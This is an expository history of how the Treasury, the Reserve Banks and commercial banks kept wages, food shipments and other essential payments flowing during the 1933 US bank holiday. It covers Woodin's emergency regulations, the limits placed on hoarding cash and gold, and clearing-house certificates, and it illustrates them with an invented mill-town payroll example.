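# Keeping essential payments running during the 1933 bank holiday

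## What stopped when the banks closed in March 1933

President Franklin D. Roosevelt signed an order closing every bank in the United States at one in the morning on Monday 6 March 1933, about a day and a half after taking office. Thousands of banks had failed in the previous three years, and for three weeks depositors had been withdrawing cash and gold faster than the banks could supply them. The first banks reopened on 13 March. During this bank holiday, people still had to collect wages and buy food. They got by on the cash they had on hand, shop credit, barter, a few banking services that the Treasury still allowed, and scrip, which is any paper that circulates locally in place of official money.

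American banks had suspended payments before, most recently in 1907. But Silber (2009) points out in *Why Did FDR's Bank Holiday Succeed?* that in those earlier episodes the banks had only refused to turn deposits into cash. In 1933 the whole payments system, including cheques, stopped for the first time.

### How money reached a worker and a grocer

Americans in 1933 paid one another with currency (notes and coins) or with bank deposits. A deposit was a bank's promise to pay currency on demand, which the owner could transfer to someone else by cheque. Deposits far exceeded currency. By Silber's figures, about $5.4 billion of currency was in circulation in the first week of January. The Federal Reserve Board's *Federal Reserve Bulletin* for April 1933 put deposits at roughly $28.6 billion at the end of 1932, counting only banks that belonged to the Federal Reserve System, which most small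 state banks did not. Banks had lent or invested most of the money deposited with them, so they could not have paid every depositor in notes at once.

Some workers were paid in cash and others by cheque, which was still fairly new. *Industry Must Set Record Straight on Payroll Card* (2013), by the law firm Paul Hastings, describes a 1924 *Time* article reporting that employees disliked pay cheques because they feared fraud and did not want to waste time getting to a bank during its opening hours. The firm adds that cheques soon became standard anyway. They were common by 1933, and an Associated Press report from the holiday, quoted in Jabaily's *Bank Holiday of 1933*, puts the difficulty of cashing them first among the average citizen's troubles. Employers could not simply delay wages or pay in whatever they had, because many of the state laws that Clark and Tracy collected for the federal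 Bureau of Labor Statistics in *Laws Relating to Payment of Wages* (1926) required pay at regular intervals and in a form that workers could freely spend.

Suppose a mill in a country town pays its workers in cash on Saturdays. On Friday the mill's cashier cashes a cheque at the local bank. By Saturday night the workers have spent much of the money at the grocer's, and on Monday the grocer deposits it at the bank, which can pay it out again the next Friday. The same notes can meet one payroll after another as long as nobody takes them out of circulation. If the mill pays by cheque, workers can cash their cheques at the bank or at the grocer's. If they go to the grocer, he deposits the cheques instead of the notes.

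A cheque between two customers of one bank needs only a pair of entries in that bank's ledger. When payer and payee use different banks, the banks have to collect from each other, a process called clearing. Richardson (2007), in *The Check is in the Mail*, describes three clearing systems that ran side by side on the eve of the Depression:

- In cities, banks formed a clearing house, an association through which they exchanged cheques and settled what they owed one another each day. There were 349 of these, although only 2,186 of the 3,805 banks in the cities concerned belonged to one.
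- The Reserve Banks, the twelve regional Federal Reserve banks that supplied currency and credit to member banks, also cleared their members' cheques. They made a bank wait up to eight business days for credit on an out-of-town cheque.
- Other banks used correspondents. A country bank kept a deposit in a bigger city bank, posted it a bundle of out-of-town cheques every day, and left the city bank to collect them.

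A country bank used its deposit at a city bank to clear cheques and counted it as part of its reserve. It also ordered coin and notes through the city bank and often had a line of credit there. Most banks had at least one correspondent bank in New York or Chicago, according to the Cato Institute, a Washington think tank. Local businesses depended on these links too. When a grocer in a mill town paid a city wholesaler by cheque, the cheque was good only if the wholesaler's bank could collect from the grocer's bank, which kept much of its ready money in the city.

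When a city bank closed, the country banks that kept reserves there lost them overnight. Some of those reserves were money not yet collected. Richardson explains that a country bank added a cheque to its reserve balance as soon as it posted it, days before collection. In November 1930 the failure of the Bank of Tennessee in Nashville brought down its correspondent network, and more than 100 banks suspended operations.

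### The run and the state closures

The final run began in Michigan. On 14 February the governor closed the state's banks for a week to prevent the failure of one Detroit trust company, then in effect extended the closure. Withdrawals stopped in Michigan but sped up elsewhere, since depositors in other states could now see that the same might happen to them. The Federal Reserve Board put the extra demand for currency between 15 February and 4 March at $1.63 billion, of which $300 million was for gold coin and gold certificates (paper money exchangeable for gold). More than half of the total came in the first three days of March.

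Much of the strain passed to New York through correspondent banking. Banks in the interior withdrew more than $750 million from their balances there to pay their own depositors. The New York banks used up their spare reserves and borrowed $664 million from the Reserve Bank of New York, whose own gold was running out. The law required a Reserve Bank to hold gold worth 40 percent of the notes it issued. According to Silber, the New York Reserve Bank's ratio had fallen to 24 percent by 3 March.

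Roosevelt and his officials said depositors were hoarding, by which they meant withdrawing currency or gold to keep it out of the banks. The proclamation that closed the banks did not define the word. On 5 April Roosevelt defined hoarding, for gold only, as withdrawing and withholding it "from the recognized and customary channels of trade". By that definition, the offence lies in what the holder does with the money after leaving the bank. It is also hard to say how much of the $1.63 billion was hoarding. Silber treats the whole rise in circulation over the four weeks to 8 March, $1.78 billion by his weekly figures, as cash held by the public. But the Federal Reserve Board noted that part of the currency that came back later in March was money banks had drawn to fill their own vaults.

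Other governors followed Michigan, and by Saturday 4 March almost every state had closed its banks or restricted them. Counts differ. Jabaily counts 37 states with banks closed or restricted that day, while the figures from the historians Silber compares range from about half the states on 3 March to 35 on 4 March. Silber used the Associated Press list for 4 March, which treats the District of Columbia as a state, and found 28 with banks closed, 10 with some or most closed, and 11 that limited withdrawals, typically to 5 percent of a deposit. Part of the confusion comes from governors who avoided the word "holiday". Indiana's governor announced that there would be no moratorium, while a new state law let banks limit withdrawals to as little as 0.1 percent of a deposit, or 50 cents for a depositor with $500.

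By then, even banks in states with lenient restrictions were in difficulty, because New York's banks had closed that morning and all twelve Reserve Banks had stayed closed. George Harrison, who ran the Reserve Bank of New York, had at first resisted a holiday for his state alone, arguing in part that banks in the rest of the country could not function without New York.

The main dates are listed below. The state closure dates come from the March 1933 issue of the Federal Reserve Board's *Federal Reserve Bulletin*, and the later dates come from an official compilation, *Presidential Proclamations, Federal Legislation, Executive Orders, Regulations, and other Documents* (1933).

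| Date in 1933 | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 February | Michigan's governor closes the state's banks |
| 25 February | Maryland follows, and many other states within days |
| 4 March | New York, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and Pennsylvania close their banks; Roosevelt takes office |
| 6 March, 1 a.m. | Roosevelt proclaims a national bank holiday, to last through Thursday 9 March |
| 9 March | Congress passes the Emergency Banking Act; Roosevelt signs it at 8.30 p.m. and extends the holiday with no end date |
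| 10 March | Roosevelt orders member banks to apply to the Treasury for a licence to reopen, and leaves other banks to the state authorities |
| 13 March | Licensed banks open in the twelve Reserve Bank cities |
| 14 March | Licensed banks open in about 250 other cities with a recognised clearing house |
| 15 March | Licensed banks begin to open everywhere else |

The Emergency Banking Act confirmed the orders Roosevelt had already given and let the Reserve Banks issue a new official currency against a wider range of bank assets. Reopening was far from complete on 15 March. By 29 March, about 12,800 of the 18,000 banks in business before the crisis held an unrestricted licence. The banks still closed were mostly small. The member banks that had reopened held about 90 percent of member-bank deposits. According to *Fighting "Fear Itself"* (Jaremski, Richardson and Vossmeyer, 2025), nearly 4,000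 banks never reopened or had to reorganise first. For their customers, the closure lasted well over a week.

### What Roosevelt prohibited

On Sunday 5 March, Roosevelt's *Convening the Congress in Extra Session* (1933) summoned Congress to meet at noon on the 9th. He proclaimed the bank holiday that night. (Silber dates the proclamation to the Sunday, but the signed text has 1 a.m. on the 6th.) The preamble gave two reasons: "heavy and unwarranted withdrawals" for hoarding at home, and speculation against the dollar abroad. Roosevelt described the holiday as a "period of respite".

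The prohibition had two parts. Under the first, banks could not pay out, export or earmark any gold, silver or currency, or do anything else that might help people hoard it. (Earmarking gold means setting it aside in the vault for a particular owner, often a foreign central bank.) Under the second, which was much broader, they could not pay out deposits, make loans, deal in foreign exchange, send credits abroad "or transact any other banking business whatsoever". Wilful violation carried a fine of up to $10,000 and, for individuals, up to ten years in prison.

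Roosevelt also defined "banking institutions" very broadly, to include the Reserve Banks, savings banks, building and loan associations, credit unions, and anyone else in the business of receiving deposits or making loans. The Treasury confirmed the next day that this included pawnbrokers and companies that financed car purchases. A family with no bank account could therefore lose its usual source of small loans too.

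The bank holiday stopped cheques as well as withdrawals of cash and gold. Roosevelt could have forbidden only the withdrawals, more or less as the banks themselves had done in 1907. The Federal Reserve Board's history of the run suggests one reason he went further. In the run's early weeks, many depositors moved their money from a bank they distrusted to one they trusted, without taking out any notes. This was as bad for the bank that lost the deposit as a cash withdrawal, because it had to use its city balances, sell assets or borrow to make the transfer. A ban on cash withdrawals alone would have left weak banks open to that drain.

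Such a broad order had a weak legal basis. Roosevelt relied on the Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917. The passage he quoted gave the president power over foreign exchange and over the export and hoarding of coin, bullion and currency, but did not mention ordinary payments by banks. Congress fixed this on 9 March by rewriting the passage to cover "transfers of credit between or payments by banking institutions".

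In the mill town, the order stopped payments at nearly every step. The mill could not draw notes for Saturday, and although it could write pay cheques, no bank was allowed to cash them. The grocer could not deposit his takings, and nobody could collect on a cheque he wrote to his wholesaler. Clearing had stopped because the order also covered the Reserve Banks and the members of the clearing houses. The town's bank could get neither notes nor credit from its correspondent in the city.

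Roosevelt did not restrict what people did outside banks. They could spend the notes they had, and shops could sell on credit. There was no overall shortage of notes. Circulation stood at $7.25 billion on 8 March, about a third more than a month earlier and the highest weekly figure in Silber's table for January to July. But much of that money was idle, and people whose savings were all in a bank had little of it.

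### Cash for wages without cash for hoarding

The government had closed the banks to stop people from withdrawing cash and gold, but people needed cash from the banks to be paid and to buy food. At the counter, a mill cashier withdrawing $2,000 for wages on a Friday looks the same as a frightened depositor withdrawing $2,000. The difference shows only on Monday, when the wages, unlike the depositor's cash, start to come back through the shops. The problem grew when the government extended the closure. The first proclamation ran from Monday to Thursday, but the extension kept the banks closed through the Friday and Saturday paydays and over another weekend.

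Any solution had to involve an exemption, which is permission to carry on a named activity while the general halt stays in force. Every exemption brings a risk of leakage, where people use that permission for the activity the halt is meant to stop, as when cash withdrawn for payroll ends up hoarded at home.

Roosevelt included a way to grant exemptions in the proclamation. He gave three powers to his Treasury Secretary, William Woodin, who could use them only with presidential approval. Woodin was a businessman who had been a director of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York until 3 March.

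The first power let Treasury Secretary Woodin, limited only by the need for the president's consent, allow any or all banks to perform "any or all of the usual banking functions". Every function was banned unless Woodin allowed it, and he could allow one function for every bank or every function for a few banks. This meant Roosevelt didn't have to list in advance every way people might hoard, but any essential payment that nobody at the Treasury had thought of stayed illegal until somebody asked about it.

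The second power was to permit, or even require, clearing-house certificates "or other evidences of claims against assets of banking institutions". A clearing-house certificate is scrip that banks issue through their clearing house against assets pledged to it. It lets a bank pay its customers something without parting with currency. Banks had used these certificates in earlier panics, but according to Richardson they circulated mainly between banks and among their better customers, usually larger businesses, rather than among workers buying groceries.

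The third power was to have banks open special trust accounts for new deposits. A bank had to keep this money separate from its other assets, in cash, at a Reserve Bank or in United States government obligations, and repay it in full on demand. A grocer could then deposit his takings without fear that they would be frozen along with his old balance, and the cash could circulate again. Of the three powers, this one carried the least risk of cash leaking out of the banks, because it drew cash in. It did not help employers whose payroll money had been in the bank since February, and who needed Woodin to use the first power quickly.

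## What the Treasury's emergency rules let banks do

Treasury Secretary Woodin began granting exemptions on Monday 6 March, the first day of the bank holiday. By the end of the month he had issued 32 numbered regulations and a series of rulings, called interpretations, on what the regulations covered. The U.S. Government Printing Office's *Documents and Statements Pertaining to the Banking Emergency* (1933) reprints the regulations and the first 13 interpretations. These texts show what a bank could lawfully do on a given day, but they are poor evidence of what banks did, because most of them permitted payments without requiring them.

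Officials drafted the first rules within hours. The Federal Reserve Board telegraphed the Reserve Banks to ask for immediate suggestions for the regulations, and its assistant secretary confirmed the telegram in a letter that Monday (McClelland, 1933). Meanwhile, bankers were asking Washington what the proclamation meant. According to *The Presidency*, a report in Time that month, Woodin told them late in the afternoon that banks could make change and lend money to keep food and animal feed moving.

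### The first exemptions

Under Regulation 1, banks could make change by swapping notes and coin for the same amount in other denominations. A grocer with a $20 note could get the small coins he needed to serve customers. Because banks took in as much cash as they gave out, hoarders could not use the exemption to add to their cash, but they could have used it to swap notes for gold. Woodin therefore banned banks from giving gold or gold certificates in change, and repeated the ban in nearly every later regulation that let cash out of a bank.

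Regulation 2 gave customers free access to their safe deposit boxes. Some boxes probably held hoarded cash, but a customer who emptied one took nothing from the bank's reserves. However, Woodin did not stop customers from putting more cash in.

Under Regulation 4, banks could keep cashing cheques drawn on the Treasurer of the United States. Anyone the federal government paid by cheque could therefore still get notes, if the bank had any, without explaining what they were for.

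Under Regulation 3, banks could return cash and cheques that customers had brought in after the last closing time, provided the bank had not yet entered them in its books. Under Regulation 5, they could accept payments on debts owed to them, in cash or any other form they were willing to take. Two days later Woodin narrowed Regulation 5 so that a bank collecting a debt for somebody else could accept only forms of payment that person had authorised. Otherwise a debtor might have paid with a claim on a frozen deposit and left the creditor holding it.

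Regulation 6, on food and feed, was the first to release cash for a particular purpose. Much freight moved on drafts, which are written demands for payment. A flour mill would ship a carload to a distant grocer and send a draft and the shipping documents to a bank in the grocer's town. The grocer paid the bank, received the documents and used them to collect the flour. With the banks shut, food could sit in a railway yard because nobody could take the payment that released it.

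Banks could now handle these drafts again. They could also pay out whatever currency they judged necessary for shipping, transporting or delivering food and feed, and do anything else essential to that trade. Woodin set no limit on the amount. But Regulation 6 covered only the movement of food, so grocers' customers still had no way to withdraw money to buy it.

Regulation 7 put into effect the special trust accounts provided for in Roosevelt's proclamation. Any bank that had lawfully taken deposits before 6 March could open them. The Reserve Banks could open matching accounts for their member banks and, temporarily, for other banks. A bank had to mark each of these deposits and withdrawals with a symbol so that the Reserve Bank could tell new money from old. Banks that had already been keeping certain deposits separate, by agreement or under state law, could now pay those out on demand too.

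Besides drawing cash back into the banks, the special accounts allowed some payments by cheque to resume. After the first banks had reopened, Harrison (1933), the head of the New York Reserve Bank, announced that his bank would collect cheques drawn on banks that still had no licence if they were marked as drawn on a special trust account. It might return cheques without the mark. A grocer whose bank was still shut could therefore pay his wholesaler by cheque again, as long as he used money deposited since the holiday began. Morrill (1933), the Federal Reserve Board's secretary, told the Minneapolis Reserve Bank on 12 March that member banks had to hold the usual reserves against these deposits.

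That day Woodin also let the banks in the Panama Canal Zone and Guam carry on all their usual business except paying out gold. The governor of the Panama Canal had reported that the Canal Zone's only bank, a branch of Chase National, did not need a holiday, and the governor of Guam had sent a similar message.

### Necessities and wages

On Monday night, banks still could not pay out a family's savings for food or a mill's payroll. Woodin addressed both problems on Tuesday 7 March with Regulation 10, the most important of the exemptions. It let any national (federally chartered) or state bank carry on its usual functions as far as was "absolutely necessary to meet the needs of its community". It listed the permitted purposes as food, medicine and other necessities of life, the relief of distress, usual salaries and wages, current spending needed to keep people in work, and "other similar essential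 purposes".

He attached four provisos:

- Banks had to take every precaution against hoarding and against unnecessary withdrawals of currency.
- State banks could not use the regulation to do anything that broke state or federal law, or a regulation made under either.
- National banks could not use it to break federal law or an order of the Comptroller of the Currency, the official who supervised them.
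- No bank could pay out gold or gold certificates.

The exemption depended on what the money was for. Woodin did not fix a sum per depositor or limit the exemption to certain customers, so a bank could pay a $2,000 payroll and refuse a depositor $50 to keep at home. "Usual" wages would cover a mill's ordinary Saturday payroll but presumably not three months' pay in advance. Because banks could exercise their usual functions for these purposes, they could also make the payments by cheque or transfer, without notes.

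Depositors had no right to their money under Woodin's exemption. A bank could use the exemption only "to such extent as its situation shall permit", so a bank with little cash could refuse even a request that plainly qualified. The proviso on state law also let states be stricter. If a governor's order with the force of law kept a state bank shut, the bank could not reopen under Regulation 10.

Woodin warned that banks, directors and officers would be "held strictly accountable" for complying with the spirit and purpose of the regulation as well as its letter. Under the proclamation, wilful violations already carried fines and prison terms. On 9 March Congress made it a separate offence for member banks to do business beyond what the Treasury allowed. The offence applied to their directors, officers and employees as individuals, and each day of violation counted as a new offence. Refusing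 a payment carried no penalty, so a banker unsure whether a request was "absolutely necessary" had a strong reason to turn it down, although he also had to live among the people he refused.

*Central Hanover Bank & Trust Company (New York, NY)*, an online record of that bank's closure, quotes a newspaper report of 8 March in which the bank announced that it was following Woodin's rulings on payrolls and necessities. Its depositors could cash small cheques if they could show that they needed the money. This evidence comes from the bank's own announcement, and a large New York bank may not be typical of country banks.

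The magazine *Financial History* (2023) reports that Woodin also allowed savings banks to pay up to $10 for urgent personal needs. No such limit appears in the 32 regulations or the 13 interpretations, so the figure may have come from local practice. The Mahwah Museum's *This Day in History* (1933) describes two New Jersey banks, in Ramsey and Allendale, that adopted a $10 limit for food and medicine over the weekend of 4 and 5 March, before Woodin had issued any regulation. The museum attributes their rules to a suggestion from the Treasury, so the Treasury may have given informal advice that never became an order.

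### How the Reserve Banks rationed cash

A bank without notes could make little use of its permission to pay wages, and the holiday also covered the Reserve Banks, which had the notes. On 7 March Woodin issued a supplementary regulation, outside the numbered series, that let the Reserve Banks supply member banks with limited amounts of currency and credit. They could also transfer money on their books between the accounts of member banks and of non-member banks that cleared cheques through them. This restarted part of the clearing system for the permitted payments.

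The Reserve Bank had to be satisfied that a bank was complying strictly with the Treasury's rules, and it could supply only what was absolutely necessary for the permitted business. Before sending cash or lending anything, it had to make the member bank do three things:

- report how much coin and currency it had on hand;
- explain what had created the need for more;
- hand over all the gold and gold certificates it owned, in exchange for other money or for credit on the Reserve Bank's books.

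The report of cash on hand kept a bank from asking for more notes when it already had plenty. The explanation let the Reserve Bank question what the notes were for, although the Reserve Bank had to rely on what the bank said. The gold requirement helped protect the country's gold, which was the holiday's other aim, because every member bank that wanted help to meet a payroll had to give up its own gold.

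Woodin made a similar bargain on 11 March. He let the federal land banks, which lent to farmers, and several other federal lending bodies reopen from the 13th, on condition that each delivered its gold within 30 days.

The supplementary regulation did less for the many small state banks outside the Federal Reserve System, because they could not use it to ask a Reserve Bank for notes. They normally got their notes from a correspondent bank in the city, but Regulation 10 in its first form allowed a bank to meet only the needs of "its community". On a strict reading, this barred a city bank from sending notes to a country bank, which served a different community.

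### Help between towns and loans for payrolls

On Friday 10 March, the day after Congress passed the Emergency Banking Act, Woodin amended Regulation 10 so that banks could help banks in other communities meet the same needs. A city correspondent bank could now lawfully send notes to a country bank for its customers' wages and groceries. The Reserve Banks could do whatever was needed to carry out such transactions.

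The amendment also widened the Reserve Banks' lending, based on the new act. Reserve Banks normally lent to member banks only against certain kinds of assets. Since 1932, a member with capital of up to $5 million that had run out of those assets could borrow against any other collateral the Reserve Bank found satisfactory. The new act made these loans available to members of any size, at an interest rate at least one percentage point above the Reserve Bank's highest ordinary rate.

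The other change let a Reserve Bank lend directly to an individual, partnership or company that needed money for its immediate payroll, if the borrower pledged United States government securities. Morrill (1933) telegraphed the terms to the Reserve Banks the same day. The loans could run for no more than 90 days, and the rate for the time being was 5 percent a year. At that rate a $2,000 loan cost about $25 for 90 days, or less than $2 for a week. Woodin announced that the Reserve Banks would open on Saturday 11 March to make these loans, just in time for many paydays.

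This exemption applied regardless of the condition of the employer's bank, so a solvent company with its deposits frozen in a failing bank could still pay its workers. The Reserve Bank took little risk because it held government securities against the loan. But an employer without such securities could not use the exemption. Woodin said the next day that the public held about $11 billion of them outside the banks, but that total doesn't show how many small mills and shops owned any. On 15 March the Federal Reserve Board (1933) advised that borrowers should use only the Reserve Bank of their own district.

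### One mill's payroll

Suppose the mill from the previous section has $10,000 on deposit at the town's bank, a member bank, and on Wednesday 8 March the mill's cashier asks for $2,000 to pay Saturday's wages. (These figures are invented.)

When a mill requests $2,000 for a week's wages, the bank first has to decide whether that is the usual amount. The easiest way is to compare the request with earlier payrolls. If the amounts match, the request fits Regulation 10. If the mill normally draws $1,200, the banker has reason to suspect that the other $800 is for another purpose, and his duty to take every precaution against hoarding would require him to ask about it.

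The bank has $800 in notes and ordinary coin and $300 in gold in its vault. It cannot pay out the gold, and it wants to keep $200 in notes for families who need food or medicine. That leaves $600 for the mill's payroll, so it asks the Reserve Bank for the remaining $1,400. It reports its cash, states what the money is for, and sends in its gold. The Reserve Bank gives it $300 in notes for the gold and either charges the other $1,100 to the bank's reserve balance or lends it that amount against its assets.

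The gold also helped the Reserve Bank. The law required 40 percent gold backing, so $300 of gold could support $750 of notes. After giving the town's bank $300 of notes for the gold, the Reserve Bank could issue another $450.

The controls on the cash ended when the mill paid its workers on Saturday. A worker who took the wages home and hid them broke none of these rules, because the proclamation restricted banks, not their customers. If the worker spent the money at the grocer's instead, the grocer could safely deposit it in a special account. The town's bank could not use those notes for the mill's next payroll, because it had to keep new deposits separate from its other assets. It would have to use other cash or apply to the Reserve Bank again.

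If the bank had been outside the Federal Reserve System, the mill would have been worse off, because the bank would have had to turn to its city correspondent, whose authority to help was doubtful until Friday. If the bank had refused the mill altogether, the cashier's only remaining option would have been to take about $2,000 in government bonds to the Reserve Bank on Saturday morning. Even then, wages would have been late in a town several hours from the nearest Reserve Bank or branch.

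### Livestock, seed and cigar stamps

Phrases such as "food or feed products" and "similar essential purposes" soon raised questions. On 7 March Woodin asked banks and the public to send them to the Reserve Bank of their district, which would consult him if no existing ruling gave the answer. Most of his rulings widened an exemption:

| Date | Interpretation | What it allowed | Regulation | Limit |
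|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 March | 1 | Livestock | 6 | On the way to slaughter |
| 7 March | 2 | Pensions, workmen's compensation, disability insurance, relief and unemployment payments | 10 | No further limit |
| 8 March | 5 | Fertiliser, and vegetable and agricultural seed for spring planting | 10 | Absolutely necessary, and for immediate use |
| 8 March | 6 | Whole grain | 6 | For processing or consumption in the immediate future |
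| 8 March | 7 | Cotton | 10 | Absolutely necessary to keep an operation running |
| 14 March | 9 | Nursery stock | 10 | Absolutely necessary to save plants already in transit, or packed for a genuine order, on 6 March |

Some of these national rules began as answers to a problem in one district. Telegrams in the Federal Reserve Board's files (1933) show that Woodin first sent his ruling on whole grain to the Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The Board telegraphed it to all twelve Reserve Banks the same day. This quickly gave every district the same answer, but it helped only people whose question reached Washington. The owner of a nursery with young trees stuck on a train had to wait until 14 March for a ruling.

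In most of the rulings, Woodin allowed purchases only for prompt use. A miller could pay for wheat to grind that week, but a dealer could not draw money to fill a grain elevator and wait for a higher price. This limit worked much like the ban on hoarding, but for goods. The rulings on seed and nursery stock also considered the harm from delay, since a farmer who missed the spring planting could lose a year's crop and nursery trees could die before they were delivered.

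The cotton ruling was the broadest reading of Regulation 10. Woodin allowed banks to release money for cotton, though it is neither food nor wages, because a mill without cotton would have to stop and its workers would lose their wages. The same reasoning would cover steel for a car plant, leather for a shoe factory, and even the coal used to make the steel. Only the words "absolutely necessary" and the judgement of individual bankers kept the exemption from covering ordinary business lending.

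Woodin did not settle every case. When the Reserve Bank of Minneapolis asked about releasing money to a cigar manufacturer for tax stamps, he replied in Interpretation 8 that the company should take the matter to the collector of internal revenue, the official to whom the tax was due. He could have treated the stamps like cotton, as something the factory needed to keep operating, but he left it to the tax authorities to find a way for the company to get them.

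One restrictive ruling of 7 March, Interpretation 3, stated that the halt covered not only ordinary banks but also pawnbrokers, car finance companies, brokers, mortgage companies, personal finance companies and everyone else in the business of making loans "of any kind, secured or unsecured". Regulation 10, which Woodin issued the same day, applied to any "national or State banking institution", and it is doubtful whether a pawnbroker counted as one. If not, a pawnbroker who lent $5 on a watch so that its owner could buy groceries was breaking the law.

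The restrictions lasted only a few days for some lenders. Regulation 21 let lenders resume normal business on 13 March if no state authority supervised them and they were neither Federal Reserve members nor federally chartered. The others had to wait for permission from their supervisors. The next day Woodin ruled, in Interpretation 10, that "mortgage loan companies" included companies that mainly dealt in real estate mortgages and certificates they had guaranteed. The Board told the Reserve Banks by telegram that this ruling had not been released to the press, so a company could be subject to a restriction that no newspaper had reported.

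### Payments that moved no cash

Many of the other regulations covered business unrelated to food or wages. Banks could hand over securities held for safekeeping (Regulation 9) and go on acting as trustees and executors, so long as they paid out no currency and did not draw on trust money deposited elsewhere in the same bank (Regulation 13). They could accept replacement collateral for a loan (Regulation 19). On 13 March, Woodin also let them send money for patent and trademark fees, at home and abroad (Regulation 26).

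He also let banks keep financing the government. They could complete payment for Treasury bills due on 6 March (Regulation 16) and buy any new government securities that the Treasury offered (Regulation 18). The Treasury had good reason to keep this market open, because $700 million of its obligations would fall due on 15 March, according to Time.

Two rules helped with cheques caught by the closure. If a bank had charged a cheque to the writer's account by 4 March, banks could finish settling it, provided no cash changed hands (Regulation 8). From 10 March, a bank could also pay a cheque written before the holiday by moving the amount from the writer's account to the payee's, if it held both accounts and the payee agreed (Regulation 17). Suppose the grocer had taken a mill worker's pay cheque on Friday 3 March. If the grocer and the mill used the same bank, the bank could now credit the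 cheque to his account. He could not necessarily spend the money, since his old deposits were still frozen, but he no longer depended on the mill to make the cheque good.

These exemptions were unlikely to cause leakage because no notes left the bank. Woodin could therefore define them by type of transaction, without the test of need that he applied to wages and food.

### Hoarding after the banks reopened

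Licensed banks began to reopen on Monday 13 March. They no longer had to show that a payment was for food, wages or some other essential purpose. But Roosevelt's order of 10 March still barred all banks from letting customers withdraw currency for hoarding, and bankers now had to apply that ban to many more customers.

Regulation 23, which Treasury Secretary William Woodin issued on Sunday 12 March, required a bank to refuse a withdrawal if it believed in good faith that the customer meant to hoard the money. Before paying out a large or unusual amount, the bank could require the customer to state under oath what the money was for.

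The sworn statement was meant to help bankers tell the mill cashier from the frightened depositor when both asked for the same sum. A depositor who planned to hoard the money had to either admit it or lie under oath. But this was a weak check, because bankers did not have to ask for a statement, Woodin did not define "large or unusual", and the regulation did not require anyone to check afterwards whether the customer had used the money as promised. A customer who wanted to hoard could also make several small withdrawals, none of which would look unusual.

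Money in the special accounts was exempt from Regulation 23, according to a Treasury ruling in the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas' *Regulations Issued by the Secretary of the Treasury under the President's Proclamation* (1933), a circular of 21 March. The ruling has a letter, L, instead of a number, which suggests that there was another series of rules besides the 32. The exemption made sense because Woodin had promised that depositors could withdraw the money without restriction, and people with cash at home might not have deposited it if a banker could later question their motives.

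The government was stricter about gold. On 8 March the Federal Reserve Board asked the Reserve Banks to list everyone who had withdrawn gold since 1 February and did not return it by 13 March, and it let them publicise the request. It later extended the deadline to 17 March and then to 27 March. Banks could identify people who had withdrawn gold because it was an unusual request, whereas a similar list for ordinary notes would have included most of the country's employers.

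Industries that worked with gold needed a separate exemption. From 13 March, Regulation 25 let Reserve Banks supply gold for customary use in a trade, profession or art. Applicants had to state under oath how much unworked gold they already had and explain why they needed more to keep people employed. Woodin also required them to keep accurate records of where the gold went, a requirement he never placed on employers who withdrew notes for wages.

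### The end of the wage exemption

For most of the week after 13 March, customers of licensed banks had nearly full use of their money, while those of unlicensed banks depended on the exemptions. Woodin confirmed that unlicensed banks could still do the business that Regulations 1 to 19 allowed. He then issued Regulation 28, which ended Regulations 6 and 10 at the close of business on Saturday 18 March.

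Banks in the New York district were notified only after the exemptions had lapsed. The notice came in the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's *Regulations Issued by the Secretary of the Treasury Under the President's Proclamations* (1933), a circular dated Sunday 19 March, which says the Treasury had informed the Reserve Bank that same day. Workers and food suppliers could have been holding cheques written on Saturday that banks could no longer honour on Monday. On 21 March, in Interpretation 13, Woodin allowed banks to honour cheques drawn under the two regulations on or before the 18th.

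He gave no reason in the regulation for ending them. By 18 March many towns had at least one licensed bank, so the need was smaller. They also became more unfair the longer a bank stayed unlicensed. An employer who drew $2,000 for wages received the full amount, but if the bank later proved insolvent, the loss fell on the depositors who had left their money in it, including people who had gone without cash because they did not qualify to withdraw it.

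Regulation 27, which Woodin issued alongside Regulation 28, supports this explanation. It let a state-chartered member bank without a licence pay out up to 5 percent of what it owed, provided that its state supervisor approved and it first set aside enough to pay the same percentage to every depositor and creditor. A bank that owed $400,000 would need a fund of $20,000 to pay the full 5 percent. The mill with $10,000 on deposit could then draw $500, whatever its payroll was, and a widow with $200 could draw $10 without explaining why she wanted it. Regulation 32, of 30 March, similarly let such banks repay deposits secured by collateral only on terms that protected everyone else from being disadvantaged.

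The Comptroller of the Currency could put a national bank without a licence in the hands of a conservator, an official who looked after its assets while the government decided its future. He appointed the first two in Detroit on 13 March. A conservator could release an equal share to all depositors and could take new deposits, which the bank had to keep separate. On 25 March, Woodin ruled that the emergency regulations no longer applied to a bank once a conservator had taken charge of it. This was a fourteenth interpretation, which the U.S. Government Printing Office pamphlet omits.

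More than 5,000 banks still had no unrestricted licence on 29 March. Those outside the Federal Reserve System could make whatever payments their state allowed, because Roosevelt had left that decision to the states on 10 March. But after 18 March, a mill whose bank was an unlicensed member of the System could no longer pay wages from its old deposit. It could pay them from new receipts held in a special account, or borrow from the Reserve Bank if it owned government bonds.

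## Clearing-house certificates and the choice of new official currency

The Treasury's exemptions let banks pay wages in notes, but only notes they already had or could get from a Reserve Bank. Roosevelt had also authorized Treasury Secretary Woodin to let banks pay in clearing-house certificates, which required no notes. New York's banks had used certificates in five panics between 1873 and 1907, and many bankers expected to use them again. On Monday 6 March 1933, more than $200 million of New York certificates were being printed, according to the United Press Association's *Banking Holiday*. But by Wednesday Woodin had decided on a new official currency instead, and the certificates never reached the public.

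### How banks created and retired certificates

In a panic, a sound bank could own plenty of good loans and bonds and still run out of notes, because it could not sell those assets quickly except at a heavy loss. A clearing house let the bank turn them into paper that the whole city would accept. Suppose the mill from the earlier examples banks in a city with a clearing house, and its bank owns $100,000 of sound business loans:

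1. The bank pledges the loans to a committee of the clearing house, which decides what they are worth.
2. The committee gives the bank certificates for less than that value, to leave a margin for loans that go bad. At 75 percent, the bank gets $75,000.
3. The bank pays the mill $2,000 in small certificates and takes $2,000 off the mill's balance. It could also lend the mill the certificates.
4. The workers spend them at the grocer's. The grocer deposits them at his own bank or uses them to repay a loan.
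5. The grocer's bank uses them to settle what it owes at the clearing house. When they get back to the mill's bank, it returns them to the committee, which cancels them and releases the loans.

The assets backing certificates varied, as did the share of their value that clearing houses would issue. Gatch's *This is not United States Currency*, a history of Oklahoma's emergency money, reports that Oklahoma City's clearing house planned to issue up to 75 percent of the value of approved assets in 1933, while Ponca City's allowed 90 percent. SPMC's *Panic Scrip Issues of 1893, 1907 and 1914*, a collectors' guide, describes a certificate from Portland, Oregon, backed by wheat, canned fish and lumber that merchants had already sold.

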